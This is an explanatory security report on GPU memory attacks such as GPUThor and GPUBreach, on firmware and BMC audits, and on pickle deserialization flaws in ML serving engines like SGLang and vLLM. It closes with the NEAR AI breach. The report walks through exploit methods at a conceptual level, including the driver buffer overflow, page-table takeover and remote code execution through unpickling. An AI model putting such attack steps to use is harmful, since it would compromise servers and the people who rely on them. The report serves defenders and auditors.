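In another test, the researchers disabled a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that handles much of a model's arithmetic. The accuracy of five image models fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, while their running time changed by less than 7 per cent. The weights stayed intact, so checking them for changes would not reveal the attack.

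### GPUBreach: from the GPU to the host

Even with the IOMMU on, the attacker could write to the buffers that the GPU shares with the kernel driver. The driver receives messages from the GSP through some of these buffers. Normally, only trusted parts of the GPU write to them, and the driver relies on this instead of checking what it reads.

Each message has a field for its length. The driver copies the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fits. Lin and colleagues entered a length that was too large, so the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote the data after it, including a pointer to where the driver writes next. By changing the pointer, they could write to any address in the operating system's memory. They used this to give their own program root access, the highest level of access on a Linux machine.

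The researchers found dozens of places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it. Some of these places have checks only in debug builds, so the drivers that customers install don't include them.

The researchers confirmed this flaw in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. They could not produce real bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4, a data-centre card, so they tested the flaw on those cards by simulating one. The flaw does not depend on Rowhammer, so an attacker who gained control of GPU memory in another way, for example through a flaw in the GSP's firmware, could probably exploit it too. Even a correctly configured IOMMU therefore offers limited protection against a compromised GPU as long as the driver trusts the buffers it shares with the GPU.

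The attacker also has to find out where the operating system keeps certain data, and the researchers assume that another known kind of leak reveals this. The attack leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it.

Other drivers have had the same flaw. In 2019, the Thunderclap project used a custom-built device to take over computers despite the IOMMU, by exploiting the operating system's trust in attached hardware. GPUBreach goes further by showing that an attacker can turn an ordinary GPU into such a device with software alone.

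NVIDIA could fix the driver without new hardware by copying data from the GPU into private memory and checking it before use. The company told the researchers that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer, but a new notice alone would not fix the driver.

### How ECC works

None of these attacks worked with ECC on. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can detect errors and correct some of them. NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred its layout by triggering errors on an A6000. They concluded that one extra byte protects each block of 16 data bytes.

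The error-correcting code adds eight check bits to each block of 128 data bits (16 bytes), for a total of 136. When the GPU reads a block, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The comparison has 256 possible outcomes. One means that there is no error. Another 136 each correspond to an error in a single bit, which the GPU flips back. The other 119 match no single flip, so the GPU reports an error that it cannot correct.

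Two flips in the same block should produce one of these 119 outcomes. Three flips can produce the same outcome as one flip elsewhere in the block. When that happens, the GPU changes a fourth bit that was correct and records a successful repair, and the program continues with four wrong bits.

Eight code bits are one too few to detect every double flip in 128 data bits, so NVIDIA's code either differs from the one the researchers inferred or also misses some double flips.

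### GPUThor

Earlier attacks flipped too few bits for two flips to be likely in the same block. They opened the decoy rows as often as the rows next to the target, which wasted most of the available time. GPUThor spends more of that time on the rows next to the target. The researchers first had to stop the GPU from merging repeated reads of the same row into one. They also found that the memory's defence activates much less often than earlier work assumed. These two advances let GPUThor open the rows next to the target 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

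| Attack | Flips per GB on the A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Off | Off | Control of the machine |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Off | Off | Control of the machine |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | On | Control of the machine |
| GPUThor | 114,488 (measured with ECC off) | On | On or off, depending on the type of error | Crashes and control of the machine |

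Lin and colleagues attacked four memory banks on each of four workstation cards for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. Bit-flip rates ranged from about 72,000 per GB on the A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. They found 387 blocks with two flips, which ECC would detect but not correct, and two blocks with three flips, which ECC might not detect. The A5000 had 306 of the blocks with two flips and both blocks with three.

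ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they flipped too few bits. The attack on the A5000 flipped 94,389 bits across four banks, which hold about 16.8 million blocks. By a rough calculation, if the flips fell at random, about 266 blocks would contain two and perhaps one would contain three, which is close to what the researchers found. Doubling the number of flips would produce about four times as many double flips and eight times as many triple flips. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per GB, even one double flip would be extremely unlikely.

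The researchers then repeated the attack with ECC on. They could do this only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct and one that it silently miscorrected.

A detected error ends every program on these cards and makes the GPU unusable until it is reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour. The researchers estimate that a cloud server under continuous attack could be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After nine such errors in one memory bank, which took less than 18 hours, the A6000 reported a fault that qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty.

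They also gained root access with ECC on. The miscorrected error did not interrupt the program, so they could continue with the GPUBreach attack, even with the IOMMU on.

Detected errors were useful too, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program after finding one, and the program can still use the corrupted data during that time. The researchers put the page tables in place beforehand and needed less than a millisecond to take over the machine. This version of the attack works only with the IOMMU off, which they say is a common default on Ubuntu. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Finding a usable error without setting off the card's protections took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

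The same attack is much faster with ECC off, so ECC still makes an attacker's work much harder. With it off, GPUThor needed 1.1 minutes on the A6000 to find a weak bit and take control, compared with almost 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

### What ECC costs and what NVIDIA advises

On cards such as the A6000, the error-correcting code (ECC) takes up part of the ordinary memory. It uses one byte for every 16, or 6.25 per cent, which is about 3 GB on an A6000. The card also has to read and write the extra data. Lin and colleagues measured the effect for GPUHammer and found that machine learning programs ran 3 to 10 per cent slower. A company that rents out GPUs by the hour therefore has a financial reason to leave ECC off.

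In its July 2025 security notice on Rowhammer, NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, which was sound advice against every attack published before GPUThor. The GPUThor team reported its findings to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked the team to keep them confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish another notice. The paper mentions that notice only as planned, so the latest NVIDIA advice it records is still to turn ECC on. GPUThor calls ECC insufficient and recommends stronger error-correcting codes, or memory chips that count how often each row opens.

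### Comparison with CPU memory

Early results suggested that GPU memory was much more resistant than CPU memory. Blacksmith, a CPU attack from 2022, flipped up to 550,000 bits per GB on DDR4, a common type of main memory, while GPUHammer flipped 16 on the A6000. GPUThor's highest rate, however, is about 70 per cent of Blacksmith's. Both rates come from the most vulnerable hardware in each study, so they do not show how typical memory compares.

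GPU memory doesn't seem unusually fragile. The A6000's weakest bit flipped after 12,300 row openings, and earlier work found a minimum of about 10,000 for DDR4. GPUThor produced many more flips than GPUHammer on the same model of card because it used better attack methods.

GPU research has followed the same path as earlier CPU research, but several years later. Researchers used bit flips in CPU page tables in 2015 and defeated ECC on CPU memory in 2019. The equivalent GPU attacks both appeared in 2026. After 2019, researchers also defeated ECC on DDR4 servers and the error correction built into DDR5 chips, so this weakness is not specific to GPUs.

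The evidence therefore suggests that researchers studied GPU memory later, and gives little reason to think that the memory itself is worse. However, servers normally use ECC for main memory, while several of the cloud GPUs in these studies had it disabled. There is also less independent evidence for GPUs. Three separate groups have flipped bits on the A6000, but GPUThor's much higher rates come from a single laboratory, which also produced GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

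### Whether the attacks reach data-centre GPUs

The attacks succeeded on workstation and consumer cards with GDDR6. Developers train large models mostly on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use stacked memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on an A30, which also uses HBM.

GPUThor also failed on several cards without HBM, including the A10, L4 and L40, which NVIDIA sells for data centres. The researchers think these cards may have different defences that require more sophisticated attacks, or that their memory may not be vulnerable. They tested only 1 GB of memory on each card, so they could have missed rare weak bits.

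In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) used Rowhammer to flip bits in an HBM2 chip. Some layers of the stack were much more vulnerable than others, and the chip had a defence that its maker had not disclosed. The researchers tested the chip directly, which gave them more control than an attacker has on a working GPU, where the memory controller and error correction hinder the attack.

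No published attack appears to have flipped bits in the HBM of a data-centre GPU. The researchers behind GDDRHammer and GeForge answer "Currently, no" on *GPU Memory Exploits* when asked whether their attacks affect the A100 and H100. They think error correction inside the memory chips probably hides single flips, but warn that attacks causing several flips at once might get past it.

Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onward can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash other customers' work. This would not help with triple flips, which the hardware wrongly treats as corrected errors. NVIDIA has not ruled out the risk for its data-centre products. Lin and colleagues report in GPUBreach that NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the GPU generations that Rowhammer may affect.

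## Audits and vendor reviews of GPU and server firmware

Researchers attacked GPU memory with little more access than an ordinary user of the card has. A reviewer with the maker's source code can look for flaws much more directly. Critics who call GPU firmware unaudited could mean that no outsider has reviewed its source code, or only that no outsider has published such a review. Private reviews probably exist, but published ones are very hard to find.

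According to a 2023 editorial for the security company IOActive by a former chief security officer of Microsoft's Cloud and AI Security group, Microsoft required its own staff and trusted outside testers to examine devices such as CPUs, GPUs and network cards, along with their firmware, before it put them into a data centre. They repeated the tests until the report came back clean. Outsiders cannot read these reports, so they don't know which GPUs the testers examined, how much source code the makers handed over or what the testers found.

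### NVIDIA's own tests and proofs

NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team attacks the company's products and the components it buys from others. In its profile of one researcher, *Adam Zabrocki*, NVIDIA mentions flaws he found in vGPU, the software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. The team has published a review of BMC firmware, but no similar report on GPU firmware seems to be public.

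NVIDIA has also rewritten some of its firmware in SPARK, a programming language that lets a tool prove mathematically how a program will behave. At the basic level, the tool proves that no input can cause a numeric overflow or make the program access memory outside the intended range. Developers can also write a contract for each procedure, which states what must be true before and after it runs. For example, the contract for a procedure that copies a message could require that the message fit into the buffer, and the tool would then flag every call for which it cannot prove this. GPUBreach exploited a missing check of this kind, but in NVIDIA's Linux driver, which is written in C.

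Most of what outsiders know about NVIDIA's use of SPARK comes from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. According to AdaCore's case study *NVIDIA*, a small team spent three months in late 2018 converting nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK. One program was a root of trust for several other security processors, and the other resized protected regions in an embedded operating system. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of that trial and more than 50 by mid-2022. The company has used SPARK for the code that authenticates the GPU's firmware image and for parts of the boot ROM. These are sensible places to start because a flaw in the boot ROM would be hard to fix.

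James Xu, who manages GPU software security at NVIDIA, told AdaCore that about 70 per cent of common CVEs cannot occur in SPARK code. He had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but called the effect on schedules "a minor annoyance" when teams applied SPARK to small, isolated pieces of code. Another engineer found no difference in speed between new SPARK modules and equivalent ones in C.

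The proofs cover only selected modules. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), a summary of a talk by two NVIDIA engineers, reports that each NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 embedded control processors. Where SPARK code calls code in another language, the tool can prove that the call is valid, but developers still have to test the results it returns. AdaCore's examples don't include the GSP's resource manager, which is exposed to commands from the host.

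A proof also depends on the right specification. If the developers forget to require that only an administrator can change a setting, the tool can prove the program correct even though anyone can change that setting. Xu said that when external auditors ask whether they need to search SPARK code line by line for misused pointers, his team can answer "Don't bother." That is reasonable for pointers, but auditors would still need to read the code for mistakes in its logic. Outsiders cannot check the proofs because the source code is closed.

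### Reviews under the Open Compute Project

Private reviews are expensive to repeat for every customer. In October 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme. Under SAFE, an independent company reviews a device's firmware once and publishes a short, signed report for all buyers (Bryankel, 2023, *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*). The Open Compute Project also wants reviewers to examine firmware updates continuously, not just the version that ships with a new device.

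Three employees of NCC Group, a security company that carries out these reviews, describe the process. According to Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, reviewers start with a threat model, a list of who might attack the device and how. The maker provides internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. The review can then have up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

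- Scope 1 looks for flaws that could compromise a component and can include reading its source code.
- Scope 2 examines how components interact and whether one wrongly trusts another.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, such as disturbing a processor's power supply to make it skip a signature check.

The reviewers give the maker a detailed report, wait for fixes and test again, but they don't issue a pass or fail. The maker decides whether to publish the short report, although the reviewers can refuse to write one if the maker withheld too much information. IOActive (2026), one of the reviewers, says that the full report stays confidential. A short report with no open issues could therefore follow a review that found nothing, or one that found dozens of flaws that the maker then fixed. A buyer can learn something from it about the current firmware, but very little about how many mistakes the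 maker tends to make.

AMD has come closest to a public review of a data-centre GPU. At the launch, Microsoft named AMD as one of the first companies to "prototype publishing" a short audit of its MI300X GPUs. It is unclear from this wording whether AMD completed and released the audit. A non-exhaustive search did not find the report, so its reviewer, scope and findings remain unknown. The search also found no SAFE report on an NVIDIA GPU or on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

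Buyers can read reports on some other server parts. SK hynix published one on a solid-state drive. AMI (formerly American Megatrends) had two products reviewed in 2024: Aptio Community Edition, which starts the server, and MegaRAC Community Edition, which runs the BMC. Both are open-source editions, so the results don't automatically apply to the closed MegaRAC firmware that many servers use.

Because SAFE sets no minimum standard, the Open Compute Project added one, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that it lists concrete security requirements for each type of device. Device makers now know, while still designing the firmware, what reviewers will expect.

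### Google's reviews of CPU platforms

CPU makers have allowed much more public scrutiny. Google has published three reviews of the firmware behind confidential virtual machines, two with Intel and one with AMD. GPU confidential computing depends on this firmware too.

Forshaw (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, announced a review of the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor inside AMD's server CPUs that controls secure start-up and runs the firmware for SEV-SNP. Google Cloud says in *Security through collaboration* that the work took several months. Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) examined the first version of TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, in *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed version 1.5 in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*.

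| Review | Access | Time | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP (Forshaw) | Source code and production chips | Several months | 19 issues |
| Intel TDX 1.0 (Aktas and colleagues) | Source code and design documents, but no test machines | Nine months | 10 security flaws and five changes for extra protection |
| Intel TDX 1.5 (Swidowski and colleagues) | Source code, documents and a working test machine | During the second and third quarters of 2025 | Five vulnerabilities, plus 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

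The 19 AMD findings ranged from incorrect use of cryptography to memory corruption in the Secure Processor's firmware. AMD fixed them all and, in August 2023, published the source code of its SEV technology so that customers could examine it (AMD, 2023).

The worst flaw in TDX 1.0 was in a signed Intel module that prepares the protected environment. The module mishandled interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current task, while returning control to ordinary software. Untrusted code could exploit this to run with the module's privileges and compromise every protected virtual machine on the computer. The reviewers also noted that all modules of this type run in the same privileged mode, so a flaw in an unrelated one could break TDX too. Intel fixed the implementation flaws before the final release and published most of the code that Google had reviewed.

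Intel did not give Google the source code for MCHECK, which verifies that the computer has been set up safely before TDX starts, for either review. Intel delivers MCHECK in encrypted form. Aktas and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their assessment therefore rely on trust.

Version 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer, and the ability to run virtual machines inside protected ones. These features and related changes added 34,862 lines of code. A joint review by Microsoft and Intel listed at least six vulnerabilities in this version. Google's team later found five in the latest production release, with help from Google's AI models.

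One of the five vulnerabilities let a malicious host take over a protected virtual machine completely. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the host could read the machine's entire decrypted state. Because migration can happen at any time, the host could wait until the customer had checked the attestation report and loaded secret data. Intel has since fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

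Researchers can also find more flaws after a review. In August 2024, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed three more SEV-SNP firmware flaws. They affected the generation of AMD processors that Google had reviewed two years earlier and the next one.

### Whether a GPU has had a comparable review

A search found no comparable published review of any GPU. Gu and colleagues published the most detailed outside study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, but they did not have the firmware's source code. A cloud provider may have reviewed that code under a confidentiality agreement. If so, its security staff know much more about the firmware than its customers do.

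Google's results give some idea of what a public review of GPU firmware might find. AMD and Intel are experienced chip makers with their own security teams, yet outside reviewers found serious flaws once they had the source code. NVIDIA's firmware performs similar tasks, so it would be surprising if it had no such flaws.

SPARK might have prevented some of these flaws. Google's list for TDX 1.0 includes an incorrect loop boundary, which a SPARK proof could catch if the error led to an invalid memory access. The interrupt flaw would have been harder to catch because it arose from how the software and processor interact at a particular moment. A tool can prove something about that interaction only if a developer has described the processor's behaviour correctly.

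### How NVIDIA examined a BMC

There is more public evidence about the server board. NVIDIA's team found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware and built nine working exploits. Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki presented the work at DEF CON in 2023, according to a history of BMC research presented at Black Hat (2026).

The team reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware taken from a device. It also found old firmware update files on the host server's unencrypted disk and used them to understand the system in more detail.

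Several flaws exposed user names and passwords. The BMC compared user names one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one, so it took slightly longer to reject a name that began correctly. The team could work out a valid name by measuring these delays. It could then use the password-leaking weakness from 2013 to get a hash of that user's password and try to guess the password on its own computers. The BMC also kept its encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them, in a database that the team could query.

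Other flaws came from management functions with too much power. One function, on by default, let any logged-in user read and write the memory of a program inside the BMC. The team used it to turn on a hidden download feature, then combined that feature with another flaw to retrieve sensitive system files.

The most dangerous mistake was in the login code. It copied data from the user into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length, and did so before verifying the password. An attacker without an account could overwrite the memory beyond the buffer and run code on the BMC.

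Many systems have defences that make a memory error like this hard to exploit. They load programs at unpredictable addresses, block code from running in memory meant for data, or place a secret value after a buffer and stop the program if it changes. NVIDIA found none of these defences in the firmware and said the exploit was not difficult to write. This finding is probably more useful than the number 18, because the next memory error in the same firmware will also be easy to exploit until AMI adds the defences.

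An intruder in the BMC keeps access after the server's operating system is reinstalled because the installer overwrites only the disk. NVIDIA's team also found that the BMC could write directly to the flash chip that holds the server's start-up settings, which gave the team one way to turn off Secure Boot. The administrator would therefore have to restore both the BMC's firmware and the start-up firmware from a trusted source. This can be difficult because a compromised BMC could report an update as installed without installing it.

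NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which fixed them and coordinated updates with its other customers. The case shows that NVIDIA's team can do thorough work and is willing to publish it when the code belongs to a supplier.

### BMC flaws found by other researchers

SCADA StrangeLove, an outside research group, found nine flaws in the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) of NVIDIA's DGX servers while studying machine learning infrastructure, according to SecurityWeek's *NVIDIA Patches AMI BMC Vulnerabilities Impacting Several Major Vendors*. One was critical and five were high severity. All nine were in AMI's firmware, so they also affected other manufacturers' servers.

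In 2023, the security company Eclypsium disclosed two flaws in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, having already reported five. According to Eclypsium's *BMC&C*, an attacker who could reach the BMC's management interface could use them to run code without logging in. TechSpot reports that Eclypsium found the flaws by analysing leaked AMI material. The source code had leaked in 2021 after a breach by the ransomware group RansomExx. Criminals could therefore study the closed firmware while most of AMI's customers could not, which weakens the case for relying on secrecy.

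Eclypsium also found CVE-2024-54085, which lets an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The list does not record how often attackers have used a flaw or against whom, and nothing links the use of this flaw to an AI cluster.

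Other makers' BMCs have had flaws like AMI's. In 2024, Tereshkin found a flaw in Supermicro's BMC firmware that an attacker could exploit without logging in. In August 2026, HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, presented more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. He had also studied BMCs in 2013, and TechSpot reports that he found many of the old weaknesses still there. His scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. NVIDIA advises operators never to expose a BMC to the internet and to put its management interface on a separate network.

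These flaws also affect conventional servers, but the operator of a GPU cluster may lose more from each compromise, because the servers are expensive and the model on them may be worth far more than the hardware.

### The extra controllers on GPU boards

GPUs can add firmware to a server. NVIDIA's HGX boards, which carry eight data-centre GPUs, have their own management controller in addition to the server's BMC. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council published an alert about two flaws that NVIDIA had fixed in the Hopper version of these boards.

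CVE-2024-0114 allowed an attacker with administrator rights on the BMC to gain the same rights on the HGX controller, then run code there or tamper with data. The AMI flaws show how an attacker might first take over the BMC. Used together, these flaws would extend a problem common to all servers to the HGX controller, which only GPU servers have.

CVE-2024-0141 was a flaw in the VBIOS, the firmware that prepares the GPU for use. A tenant with ordinary access to the GPU could cause a denial of service by writing to an unsupported location. The effect was less serious, but the attacker needed no control over the server, so a cloud provider's customer could have exploited the flaw.

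NVIDIA fixed both flaws in HGX firmware 1.6.0, but with that version a GPU could disappear from the system during start-up in NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, which extends confidential computing to all eight GPUs. Cyber Security News reports that NVIDIA advises operators who use this mode to install version 1.7.0 instead. Operators who delayed the update would have avoided this fault but stayed vulnerable to the two original flaws for longer.

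AMD's accelerators have similar components. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) lists three flaws in the MI300X's Satellite Management Controller, one of high severity. At least one resulted from poor checking of commands and could crash the controller's services. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025) describes a flaw in the AMD Secure Processor that affects one of Supermicro's MI300X systems and could let a privileged attacker write to memory outside the permitted area. Both bulletins appeared more than a year after Microsoft announced AMD's short audit of the MI300X. Without the audit report, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers found these flaws, missed them or never examined the affected firmware.

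These bulletins are useful evidence that firmware specific to GPU servers has ordinary security flaws. They usually describe each flaw in a sentence or two, which is enough to decide whether to update but not to judge how carefully the maker wrote the rest of the code.

### What a count of CVEs measures

CVE counts alone are not a reliable way to compare the security of different makers' firmware. In its platform security report, Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77 per cent more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. AMD's firmware may be less secure, but the difference could also arise if more researchers studied AMD's products or if AMD reported its own findings more readily.

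The number of CVEs in a company's firmware depends on both the quality of the code and the effort that went into examining it. Suppose one company's firmware has 100 flaws and researchers find 10, while another's has 40 and researchers find 20. The second company will have twice as many CVEs, although its firmware has fewer flaws. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in real firmware, so a CVE count alone is not enough to judge the quality of the code.

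The timing of a review also affects a vendor's CVE count. The ten flaws that Aktas and colleagues found in TDX 1.0 received no CVE numbers because Intel fixed them before release. If Google had carried out the same review a few months after release, Intel's count could have risen by ten for the same code.

CVE counts also depend on which vendor a flaw is recorded under. NIST's *CVE-2023-25505 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in AMI's code for the baseboard management controller (BMC) of NVIDIA's DGX-1 server. A count by product adds this flaw to NVIDIA's total, and because NVIDIA issues its own CVEs alongside AMI's, the same flaw can appear twice.

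Weighting flaws by severity helps only a little. For CVE-2025-33179, NVIDIA's rating assumed that an attacker would need access to a neighbouring network. The government's analysts lacked the information to judge this, so they assumed that an attack could come from any network. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports 75.6 per cent overall agreement between NVIDIA's ratings and the analysts'. When a maker publishes few details, outsiders often have to assume the worst, which can make its flaws look more severe than they are.

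Vulnerability counts would be more informative if similar reviewers spent similar amounts of time on each product with similar access. Google's reviews of AMD and Intel come closest, although the Intel reviewers had no test machines the first time. No comparable review has been published for GPUs. NVIDIA credits outside researchers on its acknowledgements page for reporting flaws, including some with 2026 CVEs. If the company gave them access to more of its source code, its CVE count would probably rise even as the firmware became safer.

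## Flaws found by reviewing the code of machine learning software

Most of the software above the GPU driver is open source, so reviewers can examine it without the maker's permission. Many of the flaws they have reported since 2024 involve pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

### Why loading a file can run code

Unlike a simple data file, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object as well as values such as numbers and text. Python carries out these instructions while it loads the file, as CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains in a notice about one such case. The instructions can call functions, which Python needs to rebuild some objects, so an attacker can write a file that starts a program of their choice. Checking the object after loading is too late because the attacker's code has already run.

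The same danger exists when programs send each other pickled objects over a network. If a server unpickles every message it receives, anyone who can send it a message can run code on it.

Pickle suits research code, where models often change structure and the person loading a file is usually its author or a colleague. It comes with Python and can save almost any object with one line of code. PyTorch used pickle for its model files, so many people relied on the format without choosing it. Security specialists knew the danger well, but the wider machine learning community did not, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI. The risk grew when people began downloading models from strangers on sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one.

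Hugging Face and Microsoft work together on picklescan, a tool that scans pickle files for dangerous instructions. Such a scanner helps against crude attacks, but attackers can search for a harmful function it doesn't recognise. EleutherAI concedes in its post that for existing PyTorch files, "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files".

Conventional software has had the same problem. In 2015, researchers demonstrated similar attacks on several widely used Java servers. The main difference is that machine learning users routinely use such a format to share files with strangers.

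### ShadowMQ: the same mistake in six projects

In 2024, Oligo Security, a security software company, examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it. Llama Stack called this function on a network socket (a point where a program accepts connections) without checking who was connecting, so anyone who could reach the socket could run code on the server.

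Oligo then looked at other serving engines, which are programs that load a trained model and use it to answer requests. It found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025.

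Oligo blames the spread of the flaw on copied code. It has good evidence of this for vLLM, SGLang and Modular, but it doesn't show that TensorRT-LLM copied the code or that vLLM took it from Llama Stack. Programmers could have chosen the same convenient function independently.

Flaws are harder to fix in copied code than in a shared package. Once a package's maintainers fix a flaw, every project that uses the package can install the new version, but the maintainers of a project that copied the code have to notice the flaw and fix it themselves. Tools that check a project's list of packages for known flaws won't warn them, because copied code doesn't appear on that list.

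The projects responded in different ways. The Hacker News, a security news site, listed the state of each one when Oligo published its findings.

| Project | Change | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | JSON instead of pickle | Fixed in October 2024 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Authentication of messages | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | msgpack instead of pickle | Fixed |
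| vLLM | A new engine as the default | Flaw still present in the old engine |
| SGLang | Partial fixes | Still vulnerable |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | Still vulnerable |

JSON is a text format, and msgpack is a more compact format for similar data. Neither stores instructions for Python to run, so switching to either removes the cause of the problem. NVIDIA instead made TensorRT-LLM check that each message comes from someone who holds a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over a machine that holds it can still send harmful messages to the other machines.

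The vLLM maintainers decided not to fix the flaw in the old engine, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165*, although Oligo describes it as fixed. They decided this because the change would have been invasive and the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They told anyone still using the old engine to keep it on a secure network, and removed it in version 0.11.0.

The vLLM flaw was also harder to exploit than the one in Llama Stack. It affected only installations that split a model across several machines. In these installations, secondary machines connected to a primary one and unpickled the data it sent, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. An attacker first had to take over the primary machine or redirect its network traffic, so the flaw was mainly useful for spreading from one compromised machine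 to the rest.

Oligo searched for the bytes that begin a ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. It says some clearly belonged to working AI servers. Oligo could not tell from the search how many of the sockets used pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown.

### SGLang in 2026

SGLang's list of users includes xAI, NVIDIA and several large cloud providers, according to Oligo. In March 2026, after ShadowMQ, CERT/CC published three more flaws in SGLang, which Orca Security, another security vendor, had found while reviewing software for serving language models. Two were in ZeroMQ services that unpickled messages from anyone who could reach them. The third was in a script for replaying the requests that led to a crash, so a developer using it could end up running an attacker's code. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

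CERT/CC also described a scheduler that unpickled incoming messages and, by default, accepted them on all of a machine's network connections. An optional feature had a similar flaw involving dill, a package that extends pickle.

On 16 July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another open ZeroMQ socket, this time in an optional backup feature. CERT/CC had received no reply from the maintainers, and no patch was available.

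Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without patches. SGLang had tried to make pickle safer with a list of forbidden functions, but the list was incomplete, so an attacker could get around it. Other flaws did not involve pickle. One revealed API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a service. Another let an outsider copy all of a model's weights if the operator had not set any API keys.

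CERT/CC acknowledged that SGLang's maintainers had started replacing pickle with msgpack. In July, however, SGLang still used pickle by default for messages between its components, and operators had to change a setting to turn it off.

In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), an entry from a threat-tracking service, listed a flaw that let remote attackers run Python code on versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. Version 0.5.10 fixed the March flaws but was also the first version with the new flaw, so users who installed it for the fixes became exposed to the new flaw.

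These notices cover 13 CVEs in SGLang in 2026, eight of which involve pickle or dill. Some affect only servers where the operator has turned on an optional feature, and most require the attacker to reach the service over a network. The total also reflects how closely reviewers looked, because after ShadowMQ they knew which functions to search for and that SGLang had not finished removing them.

Related projects make the same mistake. LMCache stores intermediate results so that serving engines don't have to calculate them again. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) describes a critical flaw in one of the software's modes, which loaded messages unsafely and let an attacker run code without logging in. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.9 until the fix in 0.5.6.

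### The breach at NEAR AI

In November 2026, an attacker used a code-execution flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that rents out access to models and advertises confidential computing. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the attacker gained control of one serving machine and moved from there to other systems. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

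The agents ran on an older system without confidential computing. But on 8 November, the attacker could also have watched requests on the compromised server, including those customers had sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored private chats or uploaded files.

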